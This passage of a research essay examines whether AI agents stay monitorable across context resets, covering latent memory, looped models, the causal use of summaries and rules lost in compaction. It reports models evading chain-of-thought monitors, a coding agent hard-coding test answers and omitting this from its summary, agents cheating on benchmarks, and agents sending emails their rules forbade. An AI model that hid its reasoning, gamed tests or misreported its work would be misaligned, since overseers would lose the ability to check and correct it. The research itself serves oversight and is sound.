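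Premise 1 can fail without any increase in depth. MEMENTO's retained cache breaks the independence condition but adds no depth, because in an ordinary transformer a cached value from one layer can feed only the layers above it. However many summaries the model writes, the number of layers limits the length of a path through the cache. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a similar case. Messages in text add no depth, so on this measure 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages and files are no deeper than one agent working alone.

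Depth matters most for misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve some planning problems, so a shallow model could plan at length only by writing its plan down. It could do simpler things without writing much. For example, the coding agent did not need a long hidden calculation to leave its shortcut out of a summary.

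Depth has known flaws as a measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high, mainly because of a routine that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers in each layer. This routine accounts for about 12,200 steps, even though it has no learned parameters and can't do any reasoning. Redwood Research considers this an error in its own definition. For ordinary designs, depth grows slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, and would double every three to four years at historical rates of investment. A switch to latent memory or latent reasoning would raise it by far more at once.

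### Memory that people can't read

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, treats the design of a system's memory as one of five sources of information for overseers. The team interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. In a summary of the report, Taylor writes that today's systems store memories and communicate with one another in text, which helps oversight. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers (vectors) or keep updating their weights between sessions. The report advises developers to preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible, and to keep logs that let someone reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

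The two kinds of memory would be hard to oversee in different ways. A vector memory is at least a separate object, so an overseer can copy, delete or replace it and see how the model's behaviour changes, even without knowing what the numbers mean. A change to the weights spreads what the model has learned through the whole network, mixed with everything else it knows. The overseer could compare the model before and after the update, but would have no separate item to inspect.

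Redwood Research counts weight updates as adding depth if the model makes them many times while working on a task, because they can carry information from the top of the network back to the bottom. It doesn't count ordinary training between tasks. That exclusion makes sense for a measure of hidden reasoning, but such training still breaks premise 1 if a later segment runs on the updated model.

| Route from earlier to later work | Does it reach the model as text? | Does it add to Redwood's depth? |
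|---|---|---|
| Text files and searchable history | Yes, when the agent opens or searches them | No |
| Text messages from other agents | Yes, when the agent reads them | No |
| Retained cache in an ordinary transformer | No | No |
| Latent memory | No | Yes |
| Frequent weight updates during a task | No | Yes |
| Ordinary training between tasks | No | No |

One commenter on the essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* compared neuralese with continual learning, in which a model keeps training as it is used. "Neuralese" is a nickname for long reasoning in a network's internal numbers. The commenter wrote that a transcript of a continually learning model's thinking "doesn’t screen off earlier thinking from later thinking", meaning that earlier thinking can affect later thinking without passing through the text. The essay's author replied that this need not be dangerous, because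 the model still has to write down the steps of any plan too long for a single pass, however it learned the facts behind them. The author allowed one exception, for a model that comes across a finished plan and remembers it.

The reply is a good defence of monitoring the whole chain of thought, but it helps less at a boundary between segments. If a model works out a plan in text during one segment and then trains on that text, it can remember the finished plan. A monitor that reads only the next summary would miss the plan, though one that read the original segment could have caught it.

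### Models that loop

A looped model runs each token through the same layers several times before it writes the next one, so *k* loops give it about *k* times the depth of one loop. Like any extra depth, looping doesn't let the model carry anything more across a reset that clears the cache. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays the argument that total depth matters more for monitoring than looping does, and that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once.

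That argument depends on how the model stores its cached values. Some looped designs let the early loops for a new token read values that late loops computed for previous tokens. Results can then travel from the top of the network to the bottom without going through a token, and the depth of the computation can grow with the length of the text. OpenAI's public statement about the depth of Astra's computation doesn't describe the model's cache.

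*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether looping makes the written reasoning less informative. The study used ByteDance's Ouro models, whose number of loops can be varied without changing anything else. In five of the eight tasks, the model received a question and the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A second model then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the guess.

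Their score accounts for the possibility that a model may not need the guess. Suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly with the guess and 20% without it. At least 60 of those 80 percentage points, or 75% of the successes, are due to the guess. If the monitor flags 60% of the successes, it scores 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. Scores are capped at 1.

When the researchers told the smaller Ouro model to hide its use of the guess, going from four loops to eight lowered the score on three tasks:

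| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Accuracy mostly held up, so the drop was not simply due to the model breaking down. On the other five tasks, the reasoning stayed about as informative as before. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that looped models were systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is noisier because the models also differed in their training. The Ouro experiment is cleaner, but it covers a single family of small models, and four loops is their normal setting. The Ouro result suggests that extra depth can make it easier for a model to leave something out when instructed to, at least on some tasks.

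If the text reveals less, an overseer might try to read the loops directly. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, tried this on a tiny looped model with 2.3 million parameters. At every loop, she trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. All of them classified the examples perfectly, but so did probes on the model from before its reinforcement learning and probes that were given only the input. The perfect scores were therefore no evidence that the probes had detected anything the loops computed. Anyone who offers a probe as a substitute for readable memory would need to run similar controls.

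### Thinking in words, then storing numbers

Coconut, a method from Meta, goes further than looping by replacing the written token with the network's final vector, which it feeds back in as the next input. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth by a thousand, to nearly five million for the 60-layer model above.

Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, built a hybrid of the two approaches. Their model reads a question in chunks of a few tokens. After each chunk it can write a short thought in words, which a small network then compresses into numbers. If *X*ᵢ is a chunk, *S*ᵢ the state it receives, *M* the main model, *T* the part that writes thoughts and *C* the part that compresses them, each step goes as follows:

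- add the state to the chunk: *X̃*ᵢ = *X*ᵢ + *S*ᵢ
- run the main model, with earlier chunks still in its cache: *H*ᵢ = *M*(*X̃*ᵢ | *X̃*₍<ᵢ₎)
- write a thought: *Z*ᵢ₊₁ = *T*(*H*ᵢ)
- compress it into the next state: *S*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*(*Z*ᵢ₊₁)

The last line is the important one for oversight because the new state depends only on the written thought. The state's numbers are unreadable, but they are computed from words that anyone can read. However, the model also keeps its cached values for all the earlier chunks, so the words are not the only path from one chunk to the next.

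On simple mathematical word problems, the model got 42.2% right, compared with 32.7% for Coconut and 60.5% for an ordinary chain of thought, and it ran 2.66 times as fast as the chain of thought. On questions that require combining two facts, it matched the chain of thought while running about 20% faster. The written thoughts also helped the researchers diagnose its errors. Many of the word problems put the question last, and the thoughts showed the model calculating the wrong quantity. When the researchers also put the question at the start, accuracy rose to 48.7%.

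These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned to write their thoughts by copying examples in plain language. Amos and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a next step, so that the model can go beyond the kind of reasoning people write. That would weaken the reason for trusting the words, because training would then reward thoughts that compress into useful numbers, whether or not they made sense to a reader.

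### Will models stop reasoning in text?

The experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant. If it does, according to the paper, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear.

The main argument for a switch is that text loses a lot of information. *13 Arguments* estimates that a token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 can carry about 17 bits, roughly as much as a single number inside the network. The internal vector that produced the token has thousands of such numbers. Much of that detail may be useless to the next step, and having to choose a word may even help by discarding noise. Still, it would be surprising if words that people developed for speaking to one another were also the best medium for a machine's reasoning.

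However, training on text takes much less compute. A transformer can learn from every token of a document in parallel, because the document already contains the words that each step needs as input. A latent reasoner has to compute each thought before it can start on the next. Amos and colleagues found that, for a method like Coconut, ten steps made training take about ten times as much compute. There is also a vast supply of human reasoning in words to learn from, but no comparable supply in vectors. The essay adds that researchers have struggled for thirty years to train recurrent networks stably, and that companies and their customers use readable reasoning to find out why a model went wrong.

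Some of these drawbacks are shrinking. Companies now use a much larger share of their computing power for training after the first stage, and that later training usually rewards a whole attempt, so processing tokens in parallel matters less. The essay leaves the outcome open but expresses doubt that companies would keep readable reasoning for safety's sake if latent reasoning proved much more capable.

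A developer could have good reason to use latent memory at the boundaries between segments while leaving the chain of thought in words. Text is attractive within a segment because it allows parallel training, but segments already run one after another, so passing a latent state between them would sacrifice little of that parallelism. The loss of information from using text is also more serious at a boundary, where a summary of a few hundred tokens has to replace thousands, than between two neighbouring tokens. But text has practical advantages at a boundary too. A different model can continue the work from a written summary, and a person can correct a mistake in it. Neither is easy with a list of one network's internal numbers.

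Outsiders may not be able to tell when a company makes such a change. OpenAI, for example, already encrypts its compaction items. In a September 2026 proposal, Redwood Research asks AI companies to disclose whether their models communicate in latent form, whether they store shared memories that way, and whether agents receive parts of one another's caches. It wants the answers to cover internal prototypes with near-frontier capabilities as well as released models.

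## Whether later reasoning depends on what the state says

Premise 2 is that later reasoning depends on the content of the carried-over state. This can be confused with two weaker claims: that the state is available, meaning it is in the model's context during the next segment, and that the model uses it, meaning the work would go differently without it. Monitoring requires that the model use the state for the meaning a reader would find in it, which doesn't follow from either of the weaker claims.

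The coding agent whose summary states that the tests pass might run them again in the next segment, in which case the statement hardly matters. It might instead move on to the documentation because of the statement. Or it might move on simply because it has a summary, and would have done so even if the summary had been about something else. An observer who saw the agent start on the documentation could not tell which of these two reasons was the right one.

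### Recomputing from the task

In Delethink and InftyThink the question stays in view after a reset, and deployed agents normally keep the task too. The next segment can therefore work out again what the state would have told it. With *q* for the task, *s* for the state and *f* for everything that comes later, premise 2 requires that

P(*f* | *q*, *s*) ≠ P(*f* | *q*, *s*′)

when *s* and *s*′ differ in meaning. If the model redoes everything from *q*, the two sides are equal, and a monitor that reads *s* is reading something the rest of the run ignores.

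How much the model can redo without the state depends on the length of a segment. If a solution fits into 8K tokens, a model with 8K segments can write it out from scratch, so the state saves it some time at most. The model needs the state only for work that doesn't fit into one segment. A developer could measure how much the model can redo by giving it the task with an empty state, letting it reason for one segment, and comparing the results with those from the real state.

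That comparison would still miss some dependence, because a model may copy a number from its state even when it could recalculate it. The developer could test for this by putting a wrong number into the state and checking whether the error appears in later work.

### Deleting, corrupting and replacing the text

| Change to the state | If the model ignores it | If the model only needs some text to be there | If the model uses its meaning |
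|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | No change | Work changes | Work changes |
| Replace it with unrelated text | No change | No change | Work changes |
| Alter one fact | No change | No change | Later work follows the altered fact |

Replacing the carried-forward text with unrelated text can confuse a model that would have managed with no text at all, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model was using the original. Changing a fact in the text and finding the changed version in later work is better evidence.

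Deletion alone can wrongly suggest that a model relies on what the deleted text says. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-235B two questions in one prompt and had it reason about each in turn. Training rewarded a correct answer to the second question and penalised anything relevant to that question in the reasoning about the first. The trained model got 96.5% of the second questions right. Deleting the first stretch of reasoning lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy in full, so the model needed some text in that position, whatever it said.

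Agents sometimes treat their notes in much the same way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested 13 models in nine environments. The agents drew on two kinds of record from earlier tasks: raw logs of successful attempts, and condensed notes with general lessons. Emptying the logs or replacing them with unrelated ones made the agents much worse at most tasks. Garbling the condensed notes or replacing them with strings of symbols usually made little difference.

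Agents can be insensitive to the content of condensed notes even when there are no raw logs to distract them. ReasoningBank stores only condensed notes, and removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. Yet agents did about as well with corrupted notes, irrelevant notes or meaningless symbols as with the real ones. Among six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones performed better but were still insensitive to the content of the notes, even though each model had written its own.

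Zhao and colleagues give three reasons: many notes were too vague to guide a decision, the models gave much more weight to the current attempt than to the notes, and the models' existing knowledge was enough for some tasks. On one set of questions that required combining facts, an agent got 62 out of 100 right with its records intact and between 63 and 65 with each corrupted version. But the notes did sometimes affect the outcome. Of the shopping tasks that Qwen3-32B completed without notes but failed with them, the notes had distracted it from the goal in 79%.

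These notes came from earlier tasks, whereas a carried-over state comes from earlier in the same task and is likely to contain details that the model can't get from general knowledge, such as an intermediate result or a file name. In the test with 64 problems described earlier, changing only the content of a short summary changed accuracy by up to 15 points. One state may therefore contain both text that affects later reasoning and text that the model ignores. A sentence like "always check edge cases" resembles the lessons that Zhao and colleagues could garble without effect, so a monitor should be wary of using it to predict what the agent will do.

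### Giving the state to another model

If a different model can continue from the state, and couldn't have succeeded without it, then some of the state's useful content must be intelligible to other models. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) cuts off one model's solution to a mathematics problem partway and gives it to a second model along with the original question. Because the second model has the question, it might succeed by starting again instead of continuing the reasoning.

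*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) adds another possibility, that the text simply contains the answer. To separate these cases, the study gives the receiving model increasingly long portions of the reasoning, and in one version lets the model continue reasoning before it answers. If the receiver succeeds only after seeing the line with the result, it probably copied the answer. If it fails from the question alone but succeeds with half the reasoning, the text has helped it think. The study finds that successful transfer has no single explanation and that the text's contribution varies.

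Agents can also learn about earlier work from the files on disk, which makes the effect of the text harder to isolate. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) passes half-finished programming tasks from one model to another, with either the full log or only a summary. The second model gets the same working files in both cases, so any systematic difference between them must come from the text. In one version, the second model writes the summary from the first model's log, which helps separate the effect of the model that writes the summary from the effect of the model that reads it.

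*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) instead keeps the receiving model fixed and changes the history it receives. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash sometimes did better with a weaker model's history than with its own. The gain was concentrated in cases where its own history included a session cut off at the 8,192-token limit. In those cases, the weaker model's history raised its score by 19.1 points. The history clearly affected the model's later work. But a history with unfinished reasoning differs from a complete one in both form and meaning, and the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

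### Taking the question away

The surest way to stop a model from recomputing the answer is to remove the question. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. The model reads a question and writes a chain of thought limited to between 50 and 150 tokens, depending on the task. The system then removes the question, and the same model has to predict the answer from the chain of thought alone. Delethink is also called "Markovian", but it keeps the question in the model's context.

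The reward for a chain of thought is

*R* = ln π(*a* | *c*) − ln π′(*a* | *c*′)

where π is the model in training, π′ is a frozen copy of the original, and *c*′ is the frozen copy's own chain of thought. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and the frozen copy gives it 20%, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.

The same network writes and reads the text, and training improves both abilities. Reinforcement learning makes useful chains of thought more likely, while a second term in the update directly improves the network's predictions from the text. In principle, the network could learn a private code this way. Viteri and colleagues therefore penalize departures from the original model's way of writing. They argue that this penalty, together with the tendencies of the training method, makes plain language easier to learn than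 a private code.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on five kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a second copy that could still see the question when it answered.

| Task | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
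| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% |

Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of a 13.2-point drop on MMLU. A short text can evidently be enough for many questions of this size. But the method didn't work everywhere. The smaller Qwen3 4B rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0% to 0.5% on the addition problems.

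To test whether the models depended on their text, the researchers damaged it in five ways, each at five levels of severity: deleting tokens, changing digits, changing other characters, and cutting text from the front or the back. On ARC-Challenge, the model that couldn't see the question lost 25.0 percentage points more than the model that could. The extra loss was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

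Addition was the exception, where the model without the question lost 1.5 points less than the model with it. Replacing 20% of the characters made both models lose about half of their correct answers. The model with the question could still see all 15 numbers, but it couldn't add them up without its running totals. A model can therefore depend on its earlier text even when it can see the whole task, if there are too many steps to redo immediately.

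The researchers also had models read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, write 50 tokens and predict the next 100. They measured how much damaging the 50 written tokens lowered the log-probability of the true continuation. The drop was larger for the model that could no longer see the article, by 0.235 at the mildest level of damage and 0.981 at the most severe. Part of that gap is built into the comparison, because when all of the written text is gone, that model has nothing left to work from, while the other still has the article. The result confirms that the bottleneck works as designed, but it provides little evidence about how much an ordinary model relies on its text.

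### What a weak reader can show

Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's chains of thought on GSM8K to three other models: Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. As Llama's training went on, all three assigned higher probability to the correct answers, roughly in step with Llama's improvement. The researchers conclude that the text contains reasoning in natural language rather than a private code, since GPT-2 should be too weak to decode sophisticated steganography.

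GPT-2's improvement shows that the text contains something useful in ordinary language. But the chains of thought that the paper prints for GSM8K and addition state the result outright. One ends with the statement that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more than the smallest, and 108 is the answer. A weak model can copy a number from such a sentence without following the steps before it.

The test also cannot rule out hidden content alongside the plain content. If a text gave the answer openly and also carried a concealed message, GPT-2 would find the answer and miss the message, and its score would be the same. GPT-2's success is convincing evidence that the answer is in plain text because GPT-2 is too weak to decode a hidden one, but that weakness also prevents it from detecting concealed messages. A stronger receiver would not solve this problem as long as the test only measures how well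 the text predicts the answer, because a concealed message about something else would not change that prediction.

Viteri and colleagues note that their method ensures the text is sufficient for the answer, but not that it reflects how the model found it. The model could work out an easy answer while reading the question and then write a plausible derivation. They think this is unlikely in practice but don't claim to have ruled it out. They also had not yet tested whether people could follow the reasoning.

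### Does needing the text make a model easier to monitor?

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues introduced the distinction between text that a model needs and text that merely rationalises its answer. They argued that monitoring had failed on tasks the models could do without their reasoning text, and that a model becomes monitorable when it needs the text.

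They tested this by giving models increasing help with hiding their reasoning. According to Schulz, the help ranged from an explanation of the monitoring to automated searches for better strategies and reinforcement learning against the monitor. Models given detailed plans partly succeeded, and strategies found by automated search worked better than plans written by people. With enough reinforcement learning, the models evaded the monitor completely. Models can therefore hide necessary reasoning, but it is hard without a lot of help.

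Schulz bases a two-part safety argument on this dependence. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning in it. The second part assumes that the information the monitor needs will appear in text the model depends on.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, challenge that assumption. A model may need its text for the task without needing it for the property that the monitor is looking for. They replace the division into necessary and unnecessary text with four levels:

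- Level 0: the model may be able to reach the answer without the text.
- Level 1: the model needs the text to reach the answer, but the monitored property may influence the answer separately.
- Level 2: the property can't have its influence separately from the reasoning in the text.
- Level 3.*m*: handling the property takes at least *m* consecutive passes through the network, mainly devoted to it.

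One of their hypothetical examples resembles the case of the coding agent with the stored answers. A model may need a long chain of thought to find out that a programming task is too hard for it, but then need no further reasoning to decide to hard-code the test results. In this Level 1 case, the text is necessary for the work, but the monitor might still find no plan to cheat in it.

Their experiments used harmless stand-ins for misbehaviour, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. As in the study of looped models, a score below 1 means the model acknowledged the fact in its reasoning less often than the fact must have influenced its correct answers.

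For Level 1, they counted only cases where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1% when made to answer immediately. They also required the fact to change the success rate by more than 8 percentage points, and estimated the rates from batches of 1,000 chains of thought. A second model judged whether each chain of thought used the fact or only repeated it, and its judgments matched human labels 93% to 95% of the time.

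For Qwen3-8B, two facts in the thyroid task scored close to zero: the patient's sex and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and the thyroxine entry at least 24%, but this influence was almost never stated in the reasoning. On a second diagnosis task, with 48 possible conditions, the scores for age and sex were also well below 1. Two other low scores, one from a task about Olympic athletes, were not statistically significant.

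The researchers then checked whether these facts might be influencing the answer only at the last moment. They took chains of thought written without the fact and found the earliest point where the model had settled on an answer. They inserted the fact into the prompt, kept the reasoning and its cached values frozen, and made the model answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must have passed through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2.

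Bürger and colleagues don't know how this happens. The fact might slightly influence many steps, or the model might use it implicitly, for instance by judging a laboratory value against the normal range for women without saying so. They studied models with up to 31 billion parameters and did not test any dangerous behaviour. The score also can't penalise a model that claims to have used every fact, and it rests on the assumption that a monitorable chain of thought should mention any fact with a sizeable effect.

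The two sets of results are compatible. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very probably tested Level 3.*m*, where the model has to spend many steps on what it is trying to hide, and they expect monitoring to work there if *m* is large enough. A monitor should then have a better chance of catching a long plan than a bias or a quick decision. Similarly, showing that a model can't continue past a boundary without its state would establish that its later reasoning depends on the state, but not that the state reveals everything that shaped it.

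### What models can do without writing anything down

Both Schulz's safety argument and the Level 1 test depend on measuring what a model can do without its reasoning text. According to Schulz, such measurements can overstate the ability if the model uses its visible reply as a scratchpad, and can understate it if the model deliberately underperforms or could have used extra, meaningless tokens. Each additional token, even a meaningless one, gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel.

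Baherwani and colleagues measured that last effect in 13 models. Each model had to answer immediately after either the question or a sequence of numbers from 1 to 100 that followed it. The sequence was the same for every question, so it held no information about the answer. The tasks were arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplying two four-digit numbers.

| Model | Arithmetic, no text | Arithmetic, after 1–100 | Multiplication, no text | Multiplication, after 1–100 |
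|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

GPT-5.5 did almost all of this without any written steps, but GPT-5.2 could not. The researchers could not insert the number sequence directly for the two GPT models or Opus 4.6, so they could count only some responses, which may have distorted those results. They could insert it for Opus 4.5, which gained 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplication.

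The extra tokens also helped with a second goal. The researchers told Opus 4.5 to withhold its answer to a multiplication whenever the result was odd, which it had to work out without writing the result down. It withheld the answer in 33.5% of the relevant cases without the number sequence and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was no less accurate. It showed no significant gain on two harder conditions.

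These are small, artificial tasks, and written reasoning helps far more than the meaningless tokens do. Extra computation may not explain all of the gain from those tokens, because in one test on Qwen3-235B the gain remained even when the researchers prevented the tokens from drawing on the question. Still, a developer who tests a model only by making it answer immediately could wrongly conclude that it needs its reasoning text.

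At a boundary, even a perfect measurement of this kind would underestimate what the next segment can do without the state. The segment can write thousands of tokens of new reasoning before it acts, so it may still easily redo a calculation that is impossible without writing.

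## Whether a summary includes what an overseer needs

A model may rely heavily on a summary from which a monitor can learn very little. Premise 3, that the carried-over state includes what matters for oversight, therefore needs its own evidence. Much of the relevant research is about whether summaries are "faithful", a word that has at least four different meanings.

### Four meanings of faithfulness

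The most familiar meaning is agreement with the source text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as how far a model's output agrees with or is supported by its input. A summary that invents a step or changes a number fails this test.

For reasoning, the survey's criterion is instead whether an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's answer. A summary that reproduces a chain of thought perfectly can still fail this criterion, because the chain of thought may have left out the real reason for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which subtle biases in the prompt pushed models towards wrong answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports similar gaps without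 planted biases, including reasoning that omits important parts of a decision.

The remaining two meanings, task-sufficiency and oversight-sufficiency, concern whether the summary contains enough for the next segment and for a monitor. If *z* is the fact that the monitor wants to know, *q* the task, *s* the summary and *h* the full history, oversight-sufficiency requires that

P(*z* | *q*, *s*, *h*) = P(*z* | *q*, *s*)

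so that reading the history as well would not change the monitor's estimate. Suppose 100 coding agents write that the tests pass, and 10 of them got there by storing the expected answers. A monitor with only the summaries can do no better than give each agent a 10% chance of having cheated. With the logs, it could pick out the ten.

The equation describes an ideal reader, and real monitors can fail even when they have all the evidence. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A summary that is sufficient for one monitor may also not be sufficient for another. In work by Algaba and colleagues, cited in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*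 (2026), how useful a reasoning summary was for predicting whether an answer was correct depended on how strong the reader was and whether it could see the prompt.

The summary from the coding agent with the stored answers does well on some of these meanings and badly on others:

| Meaning of "faithful" | Does "the tests pass" qualify? |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the source text | Yes, the tests did pass |
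| Agrees with the model's actual reasons | It gives no reasons |
| Sufficient for the task | Yes, if the task is only to pass the tests |
| Sufficient for oversight | No, it leaves out how the agent made them pass |

None of this requires intent to deceive, because the model can write the documentation in the next segment without any information about the stored answers. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) notes that two models can produce identical unfaithful summaries after entirely different reasoning.

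Li and colleagues warn that summarising a trace may also remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would use to judge how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it did in the original.

### Rules that disappear during compaction

Lost rules are easier to measure than lost shortcuts, because the researcher knows exactly which sentence the summary should have kept. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes an assistant instructed never to email anyone outside the company. When a user asks it to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer, it refuses. It then reads files and calls tools until the system compacts its context. The summary records the state of the task but not the rule, and when the user asks again, the assistant sends the contract.

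Chen built a benchmark, ConstraintRot, from nine scenarios of this kind. Each one states a rule, continues with a long stretch of harmless work and ends with a request that would break the rule. The request includes all the information the agent needs to act, so a refusal can't be due to missing details. A program then checks the agent's action, for example by looking for a recipient outside the permitted domain. Seven models went through each scenario three times under each condition, which gives 27 episodes for every percentage in this table:

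| Model | Violations with no rule | With the rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek broke the rules more often after compaction (16 episodes) than when it had never received them (10 episodes), though the difference could be chance. Chen suggests that a summary can leave out the rule while making the pending task seem normal.

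Losing the rule seems to cause the violations. For five of the models, a model judge checked whether the compacted text still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing and in none of the 90 where it remained. In a separate test on GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations 60% of the time, and restoring the rule to the same summary reduced this to zero. GLM also obeyed the rule in a long context without compaction, so length alone did not cause the violations.

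Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 episodes for each pair:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM did well in the main test largely because of its own summaries. When it worked from other models' summaries, it broke the rules about half the time. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. That is a little too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted.

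Five of the nine rules were "soft" policies that a particular organisation might adopt, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write only in English. The other four were "hard" safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the soft policies and by 6 for the hard norms.

This ratio doesn't mean that summaries drop soft policies 8.3 times as often. Models often refuse to break the hard norms even without a written rule, so losing the rule changes little. The soft policies exist only in the context, so an agent that loses one has no reason to refuse a normal request. Safety tests that use only well-known norms would therefore miss most of the problem.

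As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction made the loss worse, and violations reached 78% after four rounds. Compaction had no effect on violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved, but it raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's instruction and by 45 when it was in a memory entry.

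A monitor that reads only the summary sees what the agent sees, which is a request to email a lawyer and no rule against it. The monitor can still object if it has its own copy of the company's rules, but a rule that a user typed halfway through a session may appear only in the original conversation.

### What stronger models lose

Chen used tight limits to force compaction in short, artificial sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied frontier models on tasks that take hours and found that compaction often did little harm to the work itself. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the system compacted their context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.4 went through 15 compactions per run at the lower limit and 2 at the higher one. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on one of the three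 benchmarks, in which agents had to reproduce research papers.

The summaries included the rules less reliably than the scores. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a program it can run but not read, and must write its own version. The task sets three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation that derives from the original or wraps it. A model judge checked each summary for the three rules. Its verdicts agreed closely with a human's, and when they differed, the model was usually more lenient.

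| Model | Rules missing from an average summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 of 3 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 of 3 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 of 3 | 0% |

The summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average across the models, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a rule that has been lost does not come back.

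Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to what is on disk. An agent can reread its code to find out how far it has got, but no file contains the instruction not to use the internet. The agents' summaries were therefore close to sufficient for the task, at least as measured by benchmark scores, but often left out the standards an overseer would use to judge the work.

The missing rules did not start the cheating in these runs, however, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to omit the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

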